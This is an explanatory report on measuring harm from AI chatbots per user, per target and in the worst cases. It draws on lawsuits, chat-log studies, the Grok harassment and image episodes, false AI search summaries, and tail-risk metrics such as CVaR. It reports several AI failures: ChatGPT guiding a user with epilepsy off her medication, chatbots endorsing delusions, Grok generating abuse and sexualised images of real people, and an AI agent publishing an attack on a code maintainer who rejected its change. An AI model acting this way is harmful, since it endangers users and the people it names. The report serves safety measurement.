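In November 2025 Wan learned that Amazon was laying her off. She needed a new job by mid-February to stay in the United States. Her epilepsy treatment had cut her seizures to a few a month, but she worried that it would slow her speech in interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about cutting her daily dose of one drug, lamotrigine, by a quarter. ChatGPT called this reasonable and, as she kept asking, drew up schedules for lower and lower doses that ended at zero within weeks. Over several hours, it went from advising her to consult a doctor to praising her for managing the change herself.

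As her dose fell, Wan described trouble reading and gaps in her awareness that resembled some of her past seizures. ChatGPT attributed the reading trouble to her brain learning to regulate itself without the drug. She expressed worry about reducing the medicine at least 158 times, according to The Times. ChatGPT sometimes advised her to consult a medical professional but often did not, even when she described dangerous symptoms. Near the end, she asked whether she should start taking the drug again and taper more slowly, and ChatGPT told her to stay at zero the next day. She sent her last message on 11 February, and an acquaintance of her parents found her body three days later. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

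Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 27 October 2026, as 凤凰网 reported in *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, gave dangerous advice and encouraged Wan to hide her plans from her doctors. They also allege that its safeguards were weaker in Chinese, the language she used. No court has tested these claims, as Free Press Journal noted in *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*.

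OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care. Wan had been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after the date of death given in the suit.

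A harm rate could not have revealed this case. Wan asked about reducing lamotrigine in January, so her 158 expressions of worry fall within six weeks at most, an average of nearly four a day. Some drew sound advice, but suppose all of them had drawn harmful replies. On a service that gives a billion responses a day, those replies would have made up about four in every billion over the six weeks. They would have been only about 0.1% of the responses Wan herself received in three years. A per-user count for January and February would have ranked her near the top.

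Grading her first January question alone might not have helped either. A grader could easily have passed a reply that approved a modest reduction for someone worried about interviews. But Poolos told the Times that, given Wan's medical history, he would not have considered any reduction. Within hours, a direction-of-change measure could have detected that the advice to see a doctor was fading.

### Adam Raine

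The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The Ars Technica article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reported that, according to their complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did.

The 1,275 mentions are evidence of how much discussion of suicide one account can contain, but they don't measure how many responses were harmful. A reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and a single long reply can use the word several times. To measure harm to one user, someone would have to grade each reply in context and record its date. In its public response, the August 2025 post on long conversations, OpenAI didn't name Raine but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" and admitted that safeguards could degrade.

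### Patterns in real conversations

Lawsuits can't show how common such conversations are. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in academic research, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level.

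Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, such as by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. They also found signs that a user's view had actually become distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief, in 0.048% of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

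Risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% for software development. Software development made up about 40% of use, which lowered the overall average.

The study also found that in most groups of conversations with potential reality distortion, the problem grew as users asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and users built on the answer. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions mostly stayed at a steady level. Measuring whether a conversation gets worse would therefore catch many of the first kind but few of the second. To find the others, a developer would have to count how often the same user returned with such requests.

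Developers can't rely on users' ratings to find these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer that looked for harm mainly in complaints would miss users who were pleased with what they were told.

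The study's biggest limitation here is that it analyzed each conversation separately, so it can't show how many people had the severe ones.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the mean was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must account for much of the total. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. OpenAI has acknowledged that this model sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

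The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had an AI model label every message. On a sample, its labels matched the human majority 78% of the time, so the rates are approximate:

| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |

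The researchers checked the rarer and more serious messages by hand and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two different figures for how often they encouraged it, 17% and 33.3%, so that result needs caution.

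Some of the milder behaviours were associated with much longer conversations. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Many more replies therefore tend to follow an affectionate reply that a grader might see as a small lapse in tone. The correlation doesn't establish whether the affection prolongs the conversation or appears in conversations that were going to be long anyway.

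### Which message influences which

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examines whether delusions reinforce themselves within a conversation. The researchers analysed the order of 390,447 messages from 19 people, in logs from the same project. An AI model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, though this effect fades over time.

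The first column of figures below gives the initial strength of one message's effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1.1 roughly triples the odds. The half-life is the number of turns the affected speaker takes before the effect halves.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
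| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect nearly disappears within a few turns. The chatbot's own messages affect its later ones less at first, but that effect lasts over five times as long, so the effects of successive messages accumulate. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four effects. It added 1.09 to the log-odds, enough to raise a typical chatbot's chance of endorsing a delusion in a message from about 7% to about 19%.

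This is real-world evidence for the simple model with *a* and *b*, in which one bad reply makes another more likely. It also suggests that correcting the chatbot's first endorsement of a delusion should prevent more harm than correcting its twentieth, because the first affects everything after it.

### Replaying conversations to newer models

Researchers can also use the same logs to test models built after the conversations took place. For *DelusionEval* (2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues took 589 conversation histories from 18 of the users. They gave each model a real conversation ending with one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used another AI model to check that reply for 16 behaviours. They then discarded the reply and continued from the original transcript.

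Newer models generally did better than the chatbots in the original logs. Delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model older than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant cases, up from 25.0%. But the researchers had picked passages where the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new reply would look better by comparison. When they reran GPT-4o, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of replies, so the drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer estimate of OpenAI's progress. In other model families, some newer or larger models did worse on particular behaviours than smaller models in the same family.

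The chatbot did worse on several measures when the conversation history was longer. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the passage, it failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. In a separate analysis, they adjusted for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour in question. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping users to cause harm.

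The replay method can understate the danger because a model's bad reply isn't carried into the next turn, so its effects can't compound. It can also overstate the danger because a newer model has to continue from replies that it probably would never have written. Simulated users who respond to each new reply would avoid both problems, but the results would then depend on how closely those users resemble people like Wan. OpenAI has described new evaluations that simulate extended mental health conversations.

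### Safety summaries

Longer tests still don't help a chatbot that sees only the current conversation. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI described a feature meant to address this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of risk. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can use the relevant notes when it replies. It might then refuse to give certain details or suggest help because of what the user wrote before, even if the request looks harmless in the new chat.

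OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. It tested them on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in simulated high-risk cases that spanned several conversations. The rate of safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within a single long conversation, the wider set of updates raised it by 50% and 16% respectively. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would leave one response in ten unsafe, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave seven in ten unsafe.

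OpenAI also rated the summaries themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

The feature covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Wan wanted to speak better in job interviews, so her conversations might not have triggered it even if it had existed in January 2026. The limited retention protects privacy, but the notes could expire before a pattern that takes months becomes clear. Because the summaries are an intervention, they don't by themselves measure how many users have received repeated harmful responses. OpenAI would still need per-user counts to find out whether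 the feature reduces that number.

### Does the chatbot cause the harm, or attract people already in trouble?

People in distress may use chatbots more. Wan's illness isolated her and gave her a reason to ask about medicine. If distress leads to heavy use, harmful conversations will be concentrated among distressed users even if the chatbot makes nobody worse. People with delusions have also long included new technologies, such as radio and television, in beliefs that the technologies did not necessarily cause.

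The chat-log studies are weak evidence against this objection on their own. Moore, Anthis and colleagues recruited people who said chatbots had harmed them, and had no comparison group of equally distressed people who used chatbots without harm. The three papers also draw on almost the same 19 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. The much larger Claude study found more potential for harm among users who seemed vulnerable, which is consistent with either explanation.

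Mehta and colleagues tested the objection more directly. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs far worse (*p* < 0.001). The chatbot's messages helped predict the user's next delusional message, beyond what the user's own earlier messages could predict. But they could do so without influencing the user, for example if several nights without sleep made the user both more delusional and more likely to draw delusional replies.

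*DelusionEval* gives stronger evidence about the chatbot's side of the loop. It fixed the users' words in advance, so the replies got worse after longer histories because of how models handle the accumulated text, not because a user grew more distressed in response to the model. The evidence that those replies then make users worse is weaker. It consists of the order of messages in 19 people's logs, a theoretical model and individual cases. Together, these make the effect likely for some users but don't show how many.

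The cause of a user's distress doesn't matter for counting harmful responses, though. Telling someone with epilepsy to stay off an effective medicine is harmful whether the chatbot made that person isolated or they already were. The cause matters when someone attributes an injury or a death to the chatbot, as Wan's parents do, or predicts how many injuries a fix would prevent. If distressed people do use chatbots most, as the objection claims, developers have even more reason to measure harm per user, because the people most exposed to bad answers are also the least able to cope with them.

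An experiment that gave some users a more sycophantic chatbot would be unethical, as Mehta and colleagues point out. A developer could instead release a safety improvement to a random half of its users a few weeks early, then compare the two halves on per-user measures. Nobody would get a worse product than they already had, and random assignment would make prior distress about equal in both halves.

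## Harm to a person the output is about

Per-user measures miss harm to people who never used the model. Someone can be the subject of hundreds of abusive or false outputs without having an account, and may find out only when a stranger posts one or a customer cancels an order. A per-target measure finds these cases by grouping outputs according to the person they name or depict.

### Counting by target

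A developer first has to work out whom each harmful output is about. This is easy when the text includes a full name. But a user on a social network might reply to a photo with "change her outfit", and the grader then needs the photo, and often the account that posted it, to identify "her". For each person targeted, the developer then counts the harmful outputs over a stated period, the separate users whose messages led to them, and the days on which they appeared.

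Here are three hypothetical targets with 300 harmful outputs each.

| Target | Harmful outputs | Requesters | Days | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 300 | 250 | 2 | Many users aim the model at her |
| Ben | 300 | 1 | 90 | One user persists |
| Chloe | 300 | 280 | 200 | The model repeats a falsehood about her |

None of these three cases would visibly change the harm rate of a service that gives a billion responses a day. Per-user counts would identify the one user harassing Ben, but not the 250 people who each got one or two outputs about Ana. The cases also need different remedies. Suspending one account would protect Ben, at least until the user opened another. Ana needs a temporary limit on requests that mention her. Chloe needs a correction, because the people asking about her did nothing wrong.

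For a falsehood like the one about Chloe, it also helps to know what share of outputs about the person are harmful. Suppose Chloe comes up in one response in 100 million, and 80% of the answers about her are false. The false answers add eight harmful responses per billion, too few for any published rate to show, but anyone who asks about her will probably get one.

Names don't always identify a target. Two people can share a name, one person can appear under several spellings, and a private person in a photo may not be named. Matching faces would help, but it would intrude on the privacy of people who never agreed to it.

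### Hundreds of users and one man

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when users tag its account. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as Czopek reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025).

By 8 July Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, and users had begun asking it for violent material about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and political analyst known for arguing with racist accounts on X. Grok described him being sexually assaulted and murdered, and gave advice on breaking into his home. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025), Stancil said that by the end of the day he had counted hundreds of these outputs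 and hundreds of users asking for them.

These are Stancil's own counts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1198* repeats his figure for outputs without adding an independent one. X began deleting the worst posts after he had taken screenshots, so outsiders would now struggle to count them again.

If the counts are roughly right, this was Ana's situation. Both were in the hundreds, so the average participant probably accounted for only a few outputs, and a rule against repeat offenders would have caught few participants in time. Suppose Grok posted a million replies that day and 300 of them abused Stancil. That is 0.03% of the day's replies and, at the same daily volume, 0.001% of the month's. Counting abusive replies by target would have put him far above almost everyone else within hours.

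The case resembles a pile-on, in which many people send messages to one person in a short time, except that a chatbot wrote the messages. Stancil said that Grok had refused such requests before the update, and that once it started complying, people wanted to push it to new extremes. Grok's replies were public, so each one also showed other users that the request worked, which a private chatbot's replies would not do.

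xAI took Grok offline for a time. Musk wrote that it had been "too compliant to user prompts" and that the company was addressing this. xAI later apologised for behaviour "that many experienced" and blamed an update containing outdated code, which it said had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a passage of the company's statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI described experiments to find which instructions were responsible. One of the lines it identified told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.

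If that explanation is correct, it may show why the harm was concentrated on one person. A chatbot that copies the tone of a thread will write its worst replies in the most hostile threads, and a person with many enemies appears in those threads more often than most people.

### Millions of images, unknown numbers of people

Six months later, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Requests surged after 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

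The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Images examined | 525,000 | Random sample of 20,000 |
| All Grok images in the period | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
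| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, and its reporters checked a selection by hand. CCDH also used AI. It found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and applied their share of the sample to the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days.

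The two estimates probably differ mostly because they counted different things. CCDH included men and children and counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, while the Times made a deliberately conservative estimate for women only. Random error can't explain the gap, because with 20,000 images the margin of error on CCDH's 65% is less than one percentage point. CCDH's figure for children is less precise because it extrapolated from 101 images to more than 23,000, and chance alone could move that total by about a fifth either way.

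Figures from a third group, AI Forensics, support the general picture. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the images in a sample from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. The share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, after X limited image generation to paying users.

All of these figures count images, so the 1.8 million images could show 1.8 million women once each or 18,000 women 100 times each. Some of the images may also have no victim. AFP noted in *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) that CCDH's report didn't say how many were made without the consent of the person pictured.

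Researchers have counted the people shown on at least one other site, a forum called Mr. Deepfakes. According to Conger and colleagues, it hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At that rate, 1.8 million Grok images would show about 160,000 women, but there is little reason to expect the same rate on X. The forum was dedicated to fake sexual videos, while anyone on X could reply to a photo of a friend or a stranger.

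Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January 2026, alleging that Grok had altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, to show her naked or in other sexual contexts. She said she had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed and xAI had failed to take them down, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). X and xAI didn't answer the Times's questions about the wider episode. When AFP asked about CCDH's findings, xAI sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". In a general statement in January 2026, X said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing.

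### Who asks, and whom they target

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined requesters and targets as well as images. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to query Grok's public replies at random times, saving about twenty recent conversations each time. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the 2,039,067 conversations they collected. They analysed 50,041 of these because they couldn't retrieve the images for the other 1,436, probably because users or X had deleted some.

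The AI model Qwen3.5 flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to request a sexualised image of a real person and Grok seemed to comply. A human annotator reviewed all of them and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. The team used only one annotator to limit how many people saw disturbing material. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so consent was possible. Leaving those out lowers the share to 2.94%.

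The true share could be higher. Fontana and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 on 200 conversations that three of them had labelled, and it caught over 98% of the requests and of the cases where Grok complied. But half of those 200 came from the 5% of conversations that the model had already flagged. The result implies about one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, the model would have missed about 470 of the 47,398 it left unflagged. One miss is far too few for a firm estimate, but it weakens the researchers' view that the model missed few cases.

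The harm rate also depends on the denominator. The confirmed cases are 3.05% of the image conversations but only 0.075% of all the conversations collected, so a company could truthfully publish a figure about forty times lower by including text conversations. Both figures describe Grok after X's January restrictions. The study has no data from before the restrictions, so it can't show whether they worked.

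The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of the users in the data who had requested an image. Most appeared once, but the 170 who appeared more than once accounted for 857 cases (56.2%), and the nine most active accounted for 309, an average of 34 each. If X had blocked each user after their first confirmed case, and nobody had returned with a new account, it would have prevented 687 of the sampled cases (45%) but not the 839 first cases. Fontana and colleagues likewise conclude that restrictions on repeat requesters could reduce the problem without ending it.

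A user with 34 cases could have sexualised one former partner 34 times or 34 different celebrities once each. The study didn't match requesters to targets, so it establishes that some users persisted, but not that they persisted against any particular person. According to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, xAI accuses one user of making child sexual abuse material and argues that he manipulated the chatbot. This allegation also doesn't establish how often any one child appeared.

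The researchers used Qwen3.5 to record how many people each image sexualised, their apparent gender, their public role and, for public figures only, their name. It counted one target in 85.9% of the confirmed conversations, two in 11.6% and three or more in 2.6%. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women.

The 85.9% means that most conversations each concerned one person. It isn't evidence of repeated targeting, because about 1,300 such conversations could concern anywhere from one person to 1,300.

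The counts of named people come closer to a per-target measure. A singer and an actress were named most often, in 28 conversations each (just under 2% of the confirmed cases), followed by Donald Trump with 20 and a second actress with 19. Fontana and colleagues take this spread as evidence that the abuse isn't concentrated on a few celebrities, and for celebrities that seems right. Human annotators found that the model had identified the right person about 85% of the time.

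Private people are the larger gap. The model labelled 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but its role labels were only 52% accurate against human judgement, and the human reviewers often disagreed before settling on an answer. The model mostly confused private individuals with content creators and the category "other". The researchers consider 22.7% conservative because some people labelled as something else may also be private individuals. But the figure could also be too high if the model labelled little-known creators as private. It therefore supports little more than the claim that many targets were not famous.

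The study also couldn't detect repeated harm to the same private person, because it recorded no names for private individuals. If one user had sexualised the same classmate thirty times, the data would contain thirty separate entries for "private individual".

### Why a sample hides repetition

Even if names identify people perfectly, a sample of conversations makes repeated targeting look rarer than it is. Suppose 20 conversations sexualise the same woman, and each has an independent 5% chance of being sampled. The sample will miss her 36% of the time, include her once 38% of the time, and include her twice or more 26% of the time. So in most samples that include her, she will appear to have been targeted only once.

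The size-biased mean, which here is the number of harmful conversations about the target of a randomly chosen one, shrinks in a predictable way. If the sample catches a share *f* of conversations, then on average

sample's size-biased mean − 1 = *f* × (true size-biased mean − 1).

If every target had 20 harmful conversations, the true figure would be 20 and a 5% sample would give 1.95. A researcher who knows *f* can reverse the calculation. Fontana and colleagues don't report what share of Grok's traffic they captured, so readers can't do this for their data. If the share was 5%, the 28 conversations about each of the two most targeted entertainers would represent about 560 in just over five weeks.

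The sampling also departs from the formula's assumptions. The researchers saved recent conversations in batches of about twenty, so a burst of requests against one person could fall inside a single batch or between two batches. Deleted images also lower the count, particularly if the people who appear most often are also the most likely to get images removed. Sampling affects the data on requesters in the same way as the data on targets. Some users who appeared once will have made other requests that the sample missed, so the true share of cases from repeat requesters is probably above 56.2%.

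X could avoid the sampling problem by counting from its own logs. Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access to data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but X refused. They recommend that platforms build ways to identify repeated targeting of the same person. They also want safeguards to assess the whole conversation, including the original photo, because an edit to someone's clothes or pose may look harmless to a grader who hasn't seen that photo.

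### One falsehood tied to one name

Harm can be concentrated on one person even if nobody intends it. A model can make the same mistake whenever a particular name comes up, even when users ask in good faith.

The best-documented example concerns Wolf River Electric, a company that installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, employees found that Google's AI-written search summaries described the firm as facing a lawsuit from the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit, according to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which began its defamation case against Google. A company is only loosely a target, but the same mistake can be made about a person.

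According to the complaint, two of the sources that Google's summary cited, a press release from the attorney general and a local news article, described a 2022 lawsuit against other solar companies. Neither mentioned Wolf River. The summary apparently attached Wolf River's name to that lawsuit, and any new summary built from the same sources could repeat the error.

The wording changed from one search to the next. One summary dated the supposed lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River among solar lenders that the attorney general had sued, although the firm doesn't lend money. A developer searching its logs for copies of one false sentence would miss most of these summaries, but grouping outputs by the firm's name would put them together.

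Google's autocomplete made the false answers easier to reach. According to the complaint, when someone typed the company's name, the search box suggested adding "lawsuit" or "lawsuit Minnesota settlement". Google says these suggestions reflect other people's real searches. A false summary could therefore prompt worried customers to search for the lawsuit, and their searches could lead autocomplete to suggest it to others. Searches on the company's name alone might have had a much lower error rate than the searches Google suggested.

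Suppose Google's AI wrote a billion summaries a day, of which 100 concerned Wolf River and 80 of those were false. Those 80 would add only 0.000008 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random audit of a million summaries would have less than a 10% chance of including any about Wolf River. But asking 20 differently worded questions about Wolf River would expose the problem. If 15 of the 20 answers were false, the error rate for questions like those would almost certainly be between about 50% and 90%.

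A single false answer can also be expensive. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract over the supposed lawsuit even after the chief executive explained that Google was wrong, according to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River cites $388,000 in cancelled contracts and puts its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million. The company claimed the larger figure in a letter to Google, and that figure is much harder to trace to particular search results.

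Google acknowledged that "mistakes can happen" with new technology and said it had acted quickly to fix the problem. Yet PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reported that a search still produced the claim on 11 November 2025, fourteen months after employees discovered it. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed a filing deadline. The judge did not decide whether Google is liable.

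A German court has gone further in a similar case. Two Munich publishers complained that Google's summaries confused them with unrelated companies and so linked them to subscription traps and other fraud. According to the judgment of Munich's regional court (LG München I, 2026), they reported similar false summaries on 20 and 26 January 2026, and another on 10 February, eight days after their lawyers had warned Google. Here too, autocomplete had suggested the search, which Google didn't dispute. Later summaries included a warning not to confuse one of the names with the dubious company.

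On 28 May the court held Google directly responsible and ordered it to stop spreading most of the disputed claims. Google said it would appeal. Its spokesperson said the company invests heavily in quality so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information" (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). That may well be true, but it is an average over all the names people search for, and the publishers had complained about the answers for their own names.

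Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI products gave users a false biography of him for nearly two years, including accusations of serious sexual crimes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025). Google tried to have the case dismissed, but a Delaware judge let it proceed in July 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026). If the allegation is right, how long the false answers continued would reveal more than how many appeared on any one day, because even a few questions each week add up over two years.

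A single false answer, however terrible, is weaker evidence that harm is concentrated on one person. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was and received an invented story in which he had killed his two sons. OpenAI said that the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models. Holmen was both the user and the subject, so a per-user log would contain this answer. Only asking the same version repeatedly, preferably from other accounts, could have shown whether everyone who asked about him would get the same story.

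### An attack by an AI agent

Counting outputs works less well when one output does most of the damage. In February 2026 an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors, as he recounted on his own blog.

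Shambaugh's case looks minor by the measures above because it involved one main output on one day. The number of requesters may be zero, because an agent can publish something its operator never asked for. In a per-response rate, the post would be one step among many, alongside the agent's steps to write code, submit it and read the reply.

A chatbot's answer normally reaches one reader, but a public post can reach anyone who searches for the target's name, including a future employer. Other AI systems may also repeat the post's accusations in their own answers. Developers of agents that can publish would therefore need to record how many people saw each output and how long it stayed online, as well as the number of outputs, requesters and days.

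## Judging a model by its worst cases and worst-served groups

One blog post caused most of the harm in Shambaugh's case, so counting outputs made the attack look minor. Measures of the tail (the worst few per cent of a distribution) give severe cases more weight. To use them, a grader has to score how bad each response was, not just pass or fail it.

### Value at risk and CVaR

The two standard tail measures come from finance, where banks use them to describe bad days instead of ordinary ones. Let *L* be the harm score of a randomly chosen case, and let α be the share of cases outside the tail. If the tail is the worst 20%, α is 0.8. Value at risk (VaR) is the score at which the tail begins:

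VaR = the smallest *x* for which P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ α.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score inside the tail:

CVaR = VaR + E[max(*L* − VaR, 0)] ÷ (1 − α).

Suppose two models answer the same ten prompts, and a grader scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 10.

| Model | Scores, lowest first | Mean | VaR | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 1 1 2 2 2 2 3 3 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
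| Erratic | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 7 9 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The means are equal, but the erratic model's two worst answers average 8 and the steady model's two worst average 3. VaR wrongly ranks the steady model as worse because it measures where the tail starts, not how severe the harm is beyond that point. A harm rate can produce the same wrong ranking. If a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, the steady model's harm rate would be 30% and the erratic model's 20%.

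CVaR adds almost no information to the average harm rate when graders only pass or fail each response. If a share *p* of responses fail, and *p* is below 5%, the CVaR over the worst 5% is *p* ÷ 0.05. Fable 5.1's harm rate of 0.47% on claude.ai would become a CVaR of 9.4%. On the API, where 5.33% of responses failed, the CVaR would be 100% and couldn't rise any further. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed don't distinguish levels of severity, so a CVaR calculated from their results wouldn't be useful.

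### SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, applied CVaR to 11 language models. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges, who weren't told which model had written an answer, scored it from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the judges' scores in a way that gives extra weight to the harshest judge, then combined the four dimensions into one figure:

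*H* = 1 − (1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethics)(1 − unreliability).

An answer that scored 0.5 for bias and 0.2 on the other three would have an *H* of 0.74. The final score, called cumulative log-risk, is −log(1 − *H*). This stretches the top of the scale, so an *H* of 0.9 becomes 2.3 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The main measure is the CVaR of that score over each model's worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 prompts.

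The table gives six of the 11 models. The last column is calculated from the other two, as 5% of the CVaR divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total score from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
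| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

In Abhishek and colleagues' results, any two models whose tail risk (CVaR) differs more than twofold also differ at least 2.8-fold in mean risk. They argue that averages mislead and that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their results don't show this. Across all 11 models, mean risk varies by a factor of about 14 and CVaR by a factor of about five.

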